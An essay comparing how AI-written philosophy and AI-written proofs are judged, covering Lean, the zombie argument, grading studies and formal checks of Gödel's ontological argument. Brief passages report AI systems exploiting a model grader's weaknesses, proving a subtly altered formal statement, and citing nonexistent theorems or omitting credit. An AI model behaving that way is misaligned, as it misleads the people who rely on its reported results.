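# Judging AI-written philosophy compared with judging AI-written proofs

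## What it means to judge a proof and to judge a piece of philosophy

A mathematical proof and a philosophical essay both give reasons for a conclusion. A proof proceeds in steps from accepted starting points, called axioms, to a theorem, and mathematicians nearly always come to agree on whether the steps are correct. A philosophical essay defends a position on a question such as whether people have free will or whether the mind is purely physical. Competent readers often disagree about whether an essay succeeds, and some of them disagree about what would count as success.

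AI systems now write both proofs and philosophy, with uneven results. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach for an AI working entirely on its own. By that autumn AI systems had proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Philosophy has had no comparable breakthrough, and it is hard to say what one would look like. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI systems to drive a significant portion of philosophical research, but he also reports that journals receive many AI-generated papers of dubious quality. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a working prototype whose builders want it to supply "philosophy on demand" to people with decisions to make. Philosophers have not settled what to make of such systems.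 Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, reported on a small study that followed 16 philosophers for three years. During that time they came to recognise the formal competence of AI and drew sharper boundaries around what they would count as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been changing their standards as AI came to meet them, or seeing competent machine text may have helped them work out what they had cared about all along.

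### What the author of a proof claims

Someone who offers a proof claims only that the theorem must be true if the axioms are, not that the theorem is interesting. Klowden and Tao attribute the agreement among mathematicians to their near-universal acceptance of the same foundations. Because they share these foundations, anyone who doubts an argument can in principle insist that its author spell it out until each step plainly applies a standard rule.

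Their example is the mathematician Edward Nelson's 2011 claim that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the arithmetic of whole numbers, contradict one another. This went sharply against what mathematicians believe, but the dispute still ended in agreement. Others pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument, and Nelson accepted this and withdrew the claim.

Everyday practice is looser than this. Most published proofs are prose proofs, which mathematicians write in ordinary mathematical language for other people to check. Papers in some fields run past a hundred pages, referees do not always check them line by line, and mistakes in the literature are common. Experienced readers rely on what Klowden and Tao call the "smell" of an argument, an early impression of whether it is likely to be correct. A formal proof is written in a computer language so that a program called a proof checker can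 check it. The checker, of which Lean is the best-known example, accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules.

Besides checking that a proof is correct, mathematicians hope to learn from it why the theorem is true and whether the method will work elsewhere. They can disagree about how much a given proof offers on either count. Klowden and Tao worry about large numbers of AI-generated papers whose results are correct and new but add little to anyone's understanding. Despite these matters of judgment, mathematics differs from philosophy in having a method that everyone accepts for a large part of the judging, which is deciding whether the conclusion follows.

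### Valid arguments and sound arguments

A proof checker tests what philosophers call validity. An argument is valid if it is impossible for its premises to be true and its conclusion false. The premises need not actually be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives this example: all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises.

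A short argument about consciousness shows how far apart the two properties can lie. In philosophy a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically exactly like a human being but has no conscious experience. The simplest version of the argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* gives it, has three lines:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. Whatever is conceivable is possible.
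3. Therefore zombies are possible.

The conclusion matters because, if zombies are possible, then on most accounts physicalism is false. Physicalists hold that the physical facts about a person determine the facts about that person's mind. The argument is clearly valid, and nobody who rejects the conclusion disputes the step from the first two lines to the third.

The trouble is in the premises, starting with the word "conceivable". If it means only that a person can grasp the concepts involved without noticing a contradiction, the first premise is easy to accept but the second is false. Someone can understand what a circle is without knowing that the ratio of its circumference to its diameter is irrational, so a rational ratio would be "conceivable" to that person, although it is impossible. If a thing is conceivable only when no amount of reasoning, without observation, could rule it out,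 the second premise is more plausible but the first needs defending. David Chalmers, the argument's best-known champion, defends both. Daniel Dennett rejected the first, arguing that people who think they have conceived of a zombie have not imagined it thoroughly enough. Daniel Stoljar doubts it because we probably do not know all the relevant physical facts. Many physicalists grant that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible.

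All these people can agree that the argument is valid and still disagree about whether it is sound. Refuting the argument would not settle the larger question either, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and Michael Pelczar has argued for the possibility of zombies without appealing to conceivability.

An essayist therefore claims more than someone who writes a proof. Mathematicians can usually take their axioms for granted, but philosophers have to persuade readers to accept their premises, and often there is no further fact that both sides would accept as decisive. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call such questions conceptual. A conceptual question has no accessible correct answer to check a response against and no accepted method of settling it, but people can still make progress on it by weighing arguments. Free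 will and the nature of consciousness are standard cases. Mathematical questions, even very hard ones, are the standard contrast. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, what properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question, but a proof can settle whether a given list of such properties is inconsistent.

When no one can look up the answer to a question, a judge can still assess the arguments. Cooper and colleagues hold that this is easier and less subjective than judging conclusions. Utilitarianism, for example, is roughly the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Few would expect a panel of philosophers to agree on whether it is true, but they could probably agree that an objection about infinite amounts of well-being is nearly irrelevant to an author who has explicitly restricted the theory to finite cases. Their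 view seems right, but it helps less when an argument rests entirely on a contentious premise, because a judge can hardly rate such an argument without taking a side on the premise.

### What readers look for in an essay

Philosophers expect more of each other's papers than validity and plausible premises. Under the University of Washington's *Qualifying Paper Rubric*, which faculty use to grade graduate students' papers, a passing paper must have a clear thesis and, if others have already defended that thesis, explain what is new in the argument. The student must also state the key premises, answer likely objections (especially those already in print) and write clearly. Journal referees also consider whether the paper would matter to other philosophers if it were right.

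Hardly anyone would remove an item from this list, but people differ over how much each should count. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, proposed a set of questions for referees, which appeared in Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023). He thinks referees give too much weight to their own, often idiosyncratic, verdict on whether the argument works. He would give more weight to how original and important the paper is, and to whether people are likely to cite it, teach it or still read it in a century.

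An essay might attack the second premise of the zombie argument in a new way but leave a fairly obvious reply unanswered. A referee who follows Chappell might well recommend publication because the idea is new, the topic is central, and others can work out the reply. Another referee, who commented on Chappell's proposal, described rejecting nearly every paper that came in, some because they failed to address obvious objections, and would probably reject this one too. Both referees could have read the essay correctly and described it in the same terms, including the missing reply.

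Referees' limited knowledge may be part of the explanation. Sydney Penner, another commenter, pointed out that a referee can often spot an objection using little beyond the paper itself, but needs wide knowledge of the literature to judge originality. Penner is therefore usually more confident about objections than about originality, and suspects that objections end up counting for too much.

National assessors in the United Kingdom sided with Chappell. REF 2021's *Overview report by Main Panel D and Sub-panels 25 to 34* (2022) describes how a panel of philosophers graded 1,707 books, articles and other outputs from British universities. The panel found most of the work rigorous and reserved its highest scores for clear originality and significance. It marked down some articles from high-ranking journals, for instance because they added only incrementally to existing debates. Referees at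 those journals had presumably thought the same articles well worth publishing. The panel and the referees were answering somewhat different questions, so they did not clearly contradict each other, but their judgments show that the same article can do well by one reasonable standard and less well by another.

A contested standard is a standard of quality about which competent judges disagree. In philosophy, judges can disagree about more than how to weigh the criteria. Daily Nous' *Quality Control, Methodological Bias, and Persistent Disagreement in Philosophy* presents the case that mainstream journals demand one particular kind of rigour and one particular kind of clarity. Clarity in this sense means putting concepts and inferences into one of a limited number of standard forms, many of them borrowed from symbolic logic. On this view, the journals are taking sides between approaches to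 philosophy, though they might think they are only keeping out bad work. According to Philosophy Talk's *What Is Good Philosophy?*, raising a new question counts in a piece's favour even if its author answers the question badly. A reader who believes that will not be much troubled by the missing reply in the essay on zombies.

### Source, rated quality and actual quality

When a machine may have written a text, people tend to confuse three questions: whether judges can tell who or what wrote it, whether they think it is good, and whether it is actually good.

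An imitation test checks whether judges can tell texts by a machine from texts by a person. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, whose original test involved conversation, and Klowden and Tao consider that test effectively passed. Researchers usually measure quality with blind ratings, in which judges score a text without being told who or what wrote it. But blinding can fail to hide the source. Cooper and colleagues didn't tell their raters where each text came from, yet found it was often obvious that a language model had written it, so raters' views about machines may affect their scores.

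In mathematics it is easy to see that answering one of the three questions does not settle the others. AlphaProof, an AI system from Google DeepMind, solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Klowden and Tao describe as full of redundant or inexplicable steps. A reader might guess at once that no person had written them and might find them inelegant, but they were correct. AI-written mathematics can also look flawless and still contain a blunder, such as the assertion that all odd numbers are prime. We can say these things with confidence only because we can check whether a proof is correct without relying on how it strikes its readers.

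There is no such way for most of what matters in a philosophical essay, and the usual substitute is to ask more judges. Inter-rater agreement measures how closely different judges' verdicts on the same texts match, beyond what chance would give. Suppose two referees each reject 80 percent of the papers they read. Even if they decided at random, they would agree on 68 percent of papers (0.8 × 0.8 for joint rejections plus 0.2 × 0.2 for joint acceptances). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, divides the agreement above chance by the most there could have been. If the referees actually agree on 75 percent of papers, kappa is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

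High agreement would not prove that the judges are right, since philosophers trained in the same tradition may share its blind spots. Low agreement could mean that some judges are making mistakes, or that each is correctly applying their own standards.

The quality of a piece of philosophy may not be fully separate from what readers think of it. Philosophy Talk suggests that good philosophy may be the kind that transforms its readers, which depends a good deal on how receptive they are. If so, part of an essay's quality is its effect on people. But its soundness does not depend on that effect, since the premises about zombies are true or false regardless of how many readers they persuade.

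## How AI-written proofs are judged

Whether Lean accepts a formal proof does not depend on who wrote it or how well it reads. Prose proofs need expert readers, who mostly agree on whether a proof is correct but much less on its other merits.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof checker, and it handles proofs much as it handles other programs. Every expression in Lean has a type, which specifies what kind of thing the expression is. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that doubles numbers has the type "function from natural numbers to natural numbers". A mathematical statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression, or term, of that type.

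Take the trivial theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean it looks like this:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) : P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line names and states the theorem, with ∧ for "and" and the arrow for "implies". The second line is the proof, a function that takes a proof of "P and Q", here called h, and returns the second half of h followed by the first half.

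Lean checks the proof by working out the type of each piece. Since h is a proof of "P and Q", h.2 must be a proof of Q and h.1 a proof of P. Pairing them in that order gives a proof of "Q and P". The whole function therefore turns any proof of "P and Q" into a proof of "Q and P", as the first line requires, so Lean accepts the theorem. If the author had kept the two halves in their original order, the types would not have matched and Lean would have rejected the proof.

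Research-level proofs work the same way, except that the term can be enormous and nobody writes it by hand. People and AI systems write short commands called tactics, such as "simplify this equation" or "argue by induction", and Lean builds the term from them. Tactics are complicated programs and some have bugs, but a much smaller program called the kernel checks the finished term from scratch. A faulty tactic or a language model that writes nonsense may fail to produce a proof, but a sound kernel won't accept an invalid one. Anyone who relies on the result is mainly trusting the kernel, which is small enough that programmers have written independent versions to recheck proofs.

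A proof's length is therefore not much of an obstacle to judging it. In November 2026 the mathematician L. Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), he released the proof as a Lean formalisation, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note. We can know that the conclusion follows even though no one could read all of that closely.

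### What people still have to check

The kernel confirms that a term proves a formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people had in mind. Klowden and Tao use Fermat's last theorem as an illustration. The theorem concerns the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and it rules out any solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A first attempt at a Lean version might be:

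```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol ∀ means "for all" and ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which start at 0 in Lean. Fermat's last theorem is about numbers from 1 upwards, so this statement differs from the theorem, although it looks right. Allowing 0 gives an easy counterexample: a = 0, b = 1, c = 1 and n = 3, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. An AI system could submit this as a disproof of Fermat's last theorem, and the kernel would accept it because every step is correct, even though it disproves a different statement. Adding the conditions that a, b and c are greater than 0 fixes the problem.

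Anyone would notice this mistake, because the result contradicts a famous theorem. It is harder to catch a mistake that makes the expected theorem easier to prove. For example, if the conditions in a formal statement accidentally contradict one another, nothing satisfies them all, so Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion drawn from them. Some of Lean's conventions also differ from a textbook's. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does subtracting 5 from 3 within the natural numbers, so a formula copied carelessly from a textbook may change its meaning.

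A reader must also check the definitions, because a short statement may refer to objects defined elsewhere in terms of further definitions. Most of these come from Mathlib, a large shared library that many mathematicians have used and inspected. Klowden and Tao mention that someone could in theory "hack" mathematics by subtly altering a key definition there, but in practice relying on Mathlib usually makes a result easier to trust. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI proof from October 2026 about the zeta function, whose zeros are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. The prose paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for rigging.

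Finally, Lean lets authors assume anything as an axiom, including the theorem they are supposed to prove, and it has a placeholder called "sorry" for unfinished steps. But a built-in command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can find such gaps in seconds. Most mathematics in Lean rests on three standard axioms, and anything else on the list needs an explanation.

Authors can make formal proofs easier to check. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a post on a company blog, points out that the release listed twelve main results, with the name of each formal theorem, the file that contains it and the axioms it uses. Anyone checking the translation from mathematics to Lean therefore had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages. The list also gave the review status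 as "agent-reviewed", meaning that human peer review was still to come.

Even when the formal statement is right, a prose paper on the same theorem may contain an error that the Lean version avoids. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) reports that, for this reason, the organisers told their model judges to grade each entry's prose and code separately. Code that verified only part of a proof could earn no more than "Partial", and code that failed to compile counted as having major issues.

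### How far experts agree about prose proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 competition problems, most of them at high-school level. The 13 judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave reasons, without knowing which model had written it. Forty-three percent of the proofs were correct.

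Two judges graded about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4 percent of those. If each judge passes 43 percent of proofs, two judges deciding at random would agree about 51 percent of the time, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.80. Dekoninck and colleagues also estimated how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − p)² + p² if each makes mistakes independently with probability p. Setting this equal to 0.904 gives a p of about 5 percent. The real error rate could be somewhat higher, because some mistakes are hard for everyone to see, and two judges who miss the same one will agree.

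Most of the disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error, so clearer instructions would not have prevented them. Presumably a judge would usually have changed the verdict after seeing the error, just as Nelson withdrew his claim about the Peano axioms. By contrast, the two referees of the imagined essay on zombies have both noticed the missing reply, but disagree about how much it matters.

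Mathematicians also have disagreements of that kind, which show when graders have to do more than pass or fail a proof. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. Two experts marked each one from 0 to 7. They gave the same mark 58 percent of the time and came within one point of each other 85 percent of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa that counts large differences much more heavily than small ones, was 0.76, which is strong agreement. The experts had a detailed marking scheme, but even with one, two graders who find the same gap can differ over how many points to deduct.

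Agreement falls further when the criterion is less clear-cut. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level problems, several evaluators independently graded answers to 43 questions, which allowed 144 comparisons between pairs of judgments. The evaluators agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 66.7 percent of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic and 68.9 percent on whether it showed mathematical insight. These figures are not corrected for chance, so the evaluators may have agreed on insight only moderately more often than if they had guessed. The benchmark's regular graders know their own questions better, so they would probably be more consistent.

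Graders also have to decide how much a prose proof may leave out. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) sets out two grading policies that differ on this. Under the policy for olympiad problems, omitting a nontrivial argument that the proof needs is a substantial fault. Under the policy for research mathematics, the same omission is minor as long as the author states the claim and gives a coherent route to it, with no sign that the route fails. The same text can therefore fail as an olympiad solution and pass as a research proof. An olympiad tests whether students can carry out the argument, whereas specialists may only need to know how it goes. Formal proofs don't raise this problem because Lean allows no gaps.

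### Research-level proofs and convincing mistakes

Most competition problems have a known solution that a grader can consult, and their proofs are short. To test AI on something closer to real research, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own work in *First Proof* in February 2026. They kept the answers encrypted and gave the public and AI companies a week to attempt the questions. There was no formal grading, only discussion on a message board. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the models solved at least six of the ten. But the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check, and in some cases they could not easily tell how much of the work the AI had done by itself.

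For the second batch, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 expert referees. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe how two or three referees graded each of 39 solutions. Each solution had an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, so that nobody would know which system had produced it. The possible verdicts were essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. Some referees were unsure how to separate minor revisions from major ones, so the organisers told them to treat revisions as minor if they would trust a specialist to fix the error without seeing the correction themselves. A comprehensible and correct proof could not fall below "minor revisions", however badly the system had written it or cited its sources.

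The editors judged five solutions essentially flawless, asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three, and rejected the remaining 19. One of the essentially flawless solutions answered a question about random processes by a different method from the human authors' and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result.

On the same question, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, OpenAI's entry, claimed a complete proof that was wrong. It cited a known result as holding everywhere when it holds only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows exceptions on a negligible set. Those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. The editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble finding the mistake. On a geometry problem, the same system easily deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. Guth's paper contains no such theorem,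 and the 'theorem' was essentially the statement the system had to prove.

Referees noticed that in these failures the systems tended to write out routine steps in meticulous detail and then pass quickly over the hardest one, often with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a reference that did not support the claim. A reader who samples a few pages of such a proof will probably overrate it. One solution relied on a "fact" that nobody had proved, though the referees thought it was probably true. They debated whether to reject the paper or ask for major revisions, and spent a good deal of time trying to fill the gap.

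How often AI-written proofs are convincing but wrong depends on the reader, so it is hard to put one number on it. In more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 statements that the model could not solve the problem, all but five of them from OpenAI's o3. They also found that, on problems with a numerical or other short answer, requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer lowered o3's score by almost 30 percent and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 8 percent. These models are all from 2025, and later ones make fewer mistakes, but the lower scores show the risk of judging a proof by its conclusion.

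First Proof introduced negative scores for its third batch, in October 2026, partly so that a system would do better to give no answer than a wrong one (First Proof, 2026). Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven of the ten problems right. ProofCouncil, a program that calls Astra and other models many times and checks their work, got nine. Anthropic's system, Siege, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right.

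### Correct proofs with other faults

The second batch also showed that referees can object to a proof even when it is correct. Three systems solved a problem by Richard Schwartz about a variant of the Möbius band, and all three borrowed heavily from a paper he had recently published. Two gave him no credit, although they kept even his labels for points and shapes. The referees thought a human author who did this would have faced rejection, but they accepted the solutions with minor revisions because the mathematics was correct.

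On another problem, one referee said a correct proof had had its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out". On a third, the referees agreed that one solution was correct but not fit to publish, partly because it was far too long and used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. Philosophers make similar complaints about each other's papers, but here the referees could set them aside and still agree on whether the system had solved the problem.

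In First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution (credit to earlier work) separately. A single overall grade would have hidden most of what they found. Astra was right on seven problems, but the referees judged that only four of its ten solutions cited the literature adequately. Seven of ProofCouncil's solutions had adequate citations, but a third of its solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

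### How well model judges grade proofs

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so researchers would like to have language models do it. In 2025, models were already good at deciding whether a proof passes or fails. Dekoninck and colleagues tested models as judges on 292 proofs from their collection. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdict 89.3 percent of the time, or 90.8 percent with a majority vote over five attempts. Two human judges agree about as often, though that figure comes from a different sample of the same collection. Giving the models the official solution made little difference. Three of the four models that judged both their own proofs and other models' proofs were less accurate on their own.

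An imperfect judge can still be useful. Dekoninck and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, write eight proofs for each of a set of hard problems and then pick the best. About 26 percent of all its proofs were correct. Of the proofs it picked, 36 percent were correct when it graded each proof separately, and 47 percent were correct when it compared them in pairs, as in a tournament.

Partial credit is harder for both models and people to judge. In the grading test described in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a model is given an olympiad problem and a proposed solution, without a reference solution or marking guidelines, and has to predict which category human graders put the solution in. A version of Google's Gemini Deep Think got 50.2 percent right. Yet *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between human scores and those of an automatic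 grader for the same family of benchmarks. That grader has reference solutions and guidelines, and its scores are averaged over many problems, so individual mistakes partly cancel out. It may therefore rank AI systems correctly even if its grades for individual proofs are unreliable.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* also notes that the automatic grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs. An AI system that uses a model judge to improve its answers may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which would make its scores rise faster than the quality of its proofs. To check for this, the paper compared the automatic scores with those of human graders who did not know where the proofs came from, and the two were highly consistent.

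Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 models on their 48 marked solutions, and none agreed with the experts as closely as the two experts agreed with each other. The test is small, covering only six problems, but its planted errors imitate fairly well what makes AI-written proofs hard to grade, since each flawed proof is mostly correct and reads like a correct one throughout. For now, model judges seem good enough to filter proofs and rank systems, but they cannot yet replace a specialist when a single result matters.

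### Autumn 2026: correct, but what else?

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 open problems. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and a typical result took about three hours of computing. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered 63 percent of the 372 fully solved and another 27 percent solved in special cases. In *Those OpenAI Math Results*, Weinberg (2026) put the number of results at 337, perhaps counting only these two groups.

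The release included a complete Lean proof for 42 percent of the problems. Four days later, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, the kind of check the Fermat example shows is needed. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. Many of the other manuscripts were prose proofs that specialists would have to read, and some relied on one another. One 62-page paper is about whether any algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Its proof depended on two other new papers in the release, and nobody had confirmed those either.

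The papers were hard to read. Weinberg quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who said the work was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She compared it to the work of someone on psychedelics, but added that there was a lot to learn from "the aliens". Her complaint is more serious when a proof exists only in prose, because no one can be confident that an unreadable proof is correct. If there is also a Lean proof of the right statement, correctness is settled, but readers still lose the chance to learn from the prose why the theorem is true.

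In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which accompanied the release, OpenAI had already committed to better citations and exposition in future papers. Weinberg reports that the company's independent advisory group of mathematicians called the release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding". The group also asked for all the prompts and the model's reasoning. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of the proofs had come with prompts.

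Formal proofs are becoming easier to produce. In March, Klowden and Tao estimated that translating a prose proof into a formal one took five to ten times as long as writing the prose. By October, judging by figures from Leech and colleagues, OpenAI could release complete Lean proofs for more than 150 problems at once. If this continues, readers will less often have to rely on the prose to tell whether a difficult proof is correct.

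Credit is a separate matter, as the borrowings from Schwartz showed. The 722 manuscripts credit only "OpenAI" and list no human authors, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Klowden and Tao ask whether the usual citation system can assign credit fairly when an AI's work may draw on hundreds or thousands of hidden contributors. A proof checker cannot help, because a formal proof is valid whether or not its author cites the sources of its ideas.

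Experts can also disagree about how much a correct result adds. OpenAI's October paper on the zeta function showed that none of the function's zeros has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros from only a narrowing sliver of that region. Leech and colleagues called the result's significance unprecedented, but they were much less impressed by its originality, since the paper presents its main contribution as a way to make two existing methods work together. The mathematician Frank Calegari called it a very strong intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Riemann hypothesis was proved the following month, so the October theorem's lasting value may lie more in its methods than in its conclusion.

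If correctness becomes easy to establish, judgments like these could take up most of a referee's time. *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?* (Lehalle, 2026) quotes a 2018 talk in which the mathematician André Joyal said that once authors submitted computer-checked proofs, referees would only have to decide whether a result was interesting. He thought this would be a better job. The *IMProofBench* evaluators' difficulties with mathematical insight suggest that referees would agree less about whether a result is interesting than about whether it is correct.

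Lehalle thinks that much refereeing is already like this. In his view, a paper has to explain why its authors chose the problem and their approach to it. It should also show which steps are weak enough to need improving and which are strong enough to reuse elsewhere. Pythagoras' theorem, for instance, has one proof that cuts up areas and another that compares similar triangles. Both are correct, but they suggest different things to try next. A reader cannot learn any of this from Lean code alone, because it mixes the main argument with all the supporting detail. Lehalle recalls that when he published a paper in 2018, much of the discussion was about whether to split it in two, and nobody questioned the proofs.

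## Proof checkers applied to philosophical arguments

A proof checker can check a philosophical argument the same way it checks a proof in number theory, once someone has written the premises and the conclusion in a formal language. Philosophers and computer scientists have done this most thoroughly for ontological arguments, which try to establish by reasoning alone that God exists. These arguments suit the method because they are short and are presented as strict deductions.

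### Gödel's axioms

In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel showed his colleague Dana Scott a brief sketch of an ontological argument that he had been working on for decades. Scott soon presented a slightly altered version in a seminar at Princeton. As Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*, set it out, the argument leaves one notion undefined, that of a "positive" property. A being is Godlike if it has every positive property. Scott's version has five axioms:

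1. For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both.
2. Whatever a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
3. Being Godlike is positive.
4. A positive property is necessarily positive.
5. Necessary existence is positive.

The fifth axiom relies on two definitions. An essence of a thing is a property it has that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing has necessary existence if, for each of its essences, there must be something with that essence.

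The first half of the argument shows that a Godlike being is possible. Suppose that nothing could have a certain positive property. That property would trivially imply every property, including its own negation. By axiom 2 the negation would then be positive too, which contradicts axiom 1. So it must be possible for something to have any given positive property, and by axiom 3 this includes being Godlike.

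The second half moves from possible to necessary existence. A Godlike being has only positive properties, because if it had a property that was not positive, axiom 1 would make the negation positive and the being would have that too. Axiom 4 makes the same properties positive in every possible world (every complete way things could have been), so anything Godlike in any world has them all. Being Godlike is therefore an essence of any Godlike being. Such a being also has necessary existence by axiom 5, so if there is one in any possible world, there is one in every world. The first half showed that there is one in at least one possible world, so there is one in all of them.

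### What the provers established

*Automating Gödel's Ontological Proof of God's Existence with Higher-order Automated Theorem Provers* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2014) reported that computers had derived the necessary existence of God from these premises. The computers ran automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by applying logical rules and do not use language models. Scott's version of the argument is valid, and Isabelle, a proof checker comparable to Lean, can verify the result once the provers have found it.

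Philosophers usually formulate the argument in S5, a fairly strong logic of possibility and necessity. Formal work by Benzmüller and Scott confirmed that the conclusion also follows in a weaker system, in which whatever is true is necessarily possible. Objecting that S5 is too strong is therefore not enough to reject the argument.

In 2013 the prover Leo-II found that Gödel's own axioms, in his 1970 manuscript, contradict one another. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo say in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that it took them a long time to understand the prover's derivation, but the idea turns out to be simple. Gödel's definition of an essence left out the requirement that a thing have the property that is its essence. Nothing can have the property of not being identical to itself, so that property trivially implies every property and, by Gödel's definition, counts as an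 essence of everything. If anything had necessary existence, something would then have to be not identical to itself, so nothing could have necessary existence. But necessary existence is a positive property, and it must be possible for something to have any positive property.

Because the axioms in Gödel's manuscript were contradictory, a checker would have accepted proofs from them both that God exists and that God does not. Scott had added the missing requirement years earlier because it seemed natural, without noticing that it removed a contradiction. Gödel's earlier notes also include the requirement.

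People disagree about how much this discovery mattered. In a 2022 mailing-list thread, *Odifreddi: Gödel's proof of the existence of God*, Timothy Chow called the flaw a minor bug, pointing out that people already knew there was a problem with the literal text and how to repair it. Benzmüller replied that, as far as he knew, nobody had found the inconsistency itself before Leo-II did. Both seem to be right. The discovery was new and corrected the historical record, but it did not affect the position of anyone who defended Scott's version.

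The third finding is more awkward for the argument's defenders. The axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result known as modal collapse. Suppose a coin landed heads. A Godlike being then has the property of being such that the coin landed heads. Since being Godlike is an essence, it implies that property in every possible world. The axioms also imply that every possible world contains a Godlike being, so the coin landed heads in all of them. The same reasoning applies to every other truth.

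The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel published this objection in 1987, and philosophers had already revised the axioms in response when the provers confirmed it. But people disagree about whether it is an objection. Benzmüller and Scott think it reasonable to assume that Gödel wanted this consequence. Someone who is sure that the coin could have landed tails will conclude that at least one axiom is false, while someone with Gödel's outlook may accept the axioms and conclude that it could not have.

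### Finding the axiom responsible

A dispute from 2026 shows what formal work can add once everyone knows that the collapse follows. Piergiorgio Odifreddi and Thiago Gomes had argued that any theory in which the positive properties form an ultrafilter generated by God entails the collapse. Roughly, an ultrafilter of properties contains either each property or its negation, but not both. It also contains whatever its members imply, including the conjunction of any two of them. God generates the ultrafilter if the positive properties are exactly those that God has.

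Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, refuted this with a small counterexample. It has two possible worlds and one individual, who exists in both. The positive properties in each world are the properties the individual has there. The individual is therefore Godlike in both worlds, and the positive properties in each world form an ultrafilter. But a sentence can still be true in one world and false in the other, so there is no modal collapse.

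Axiom 4 fails in this example because the list of positive properties changes from world to world. Benzmüller then proved that, if the positive properties form an ultrafilter in each world, the collapse is equivalent to axiom 4. He grants that if "ultrafilter" means one fixed list for all worlds, Odifreddi and Gomes are right about Gödel's kind of positive property. The remaining disagreement is over whether the fixed list should count as part of the ultrafilter structure.

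The counterexample refutes a claim about logical consequence, which is real progress, but only on a narrow question. It counts a property as positive merely because one individual happens to have it, so no one would propose it as an account of perfection. A defender of Gödel who wants to drop axiom 4 still has to explain why the properties that make a being perfect might have been different.

### Why the axioms remain in dispute

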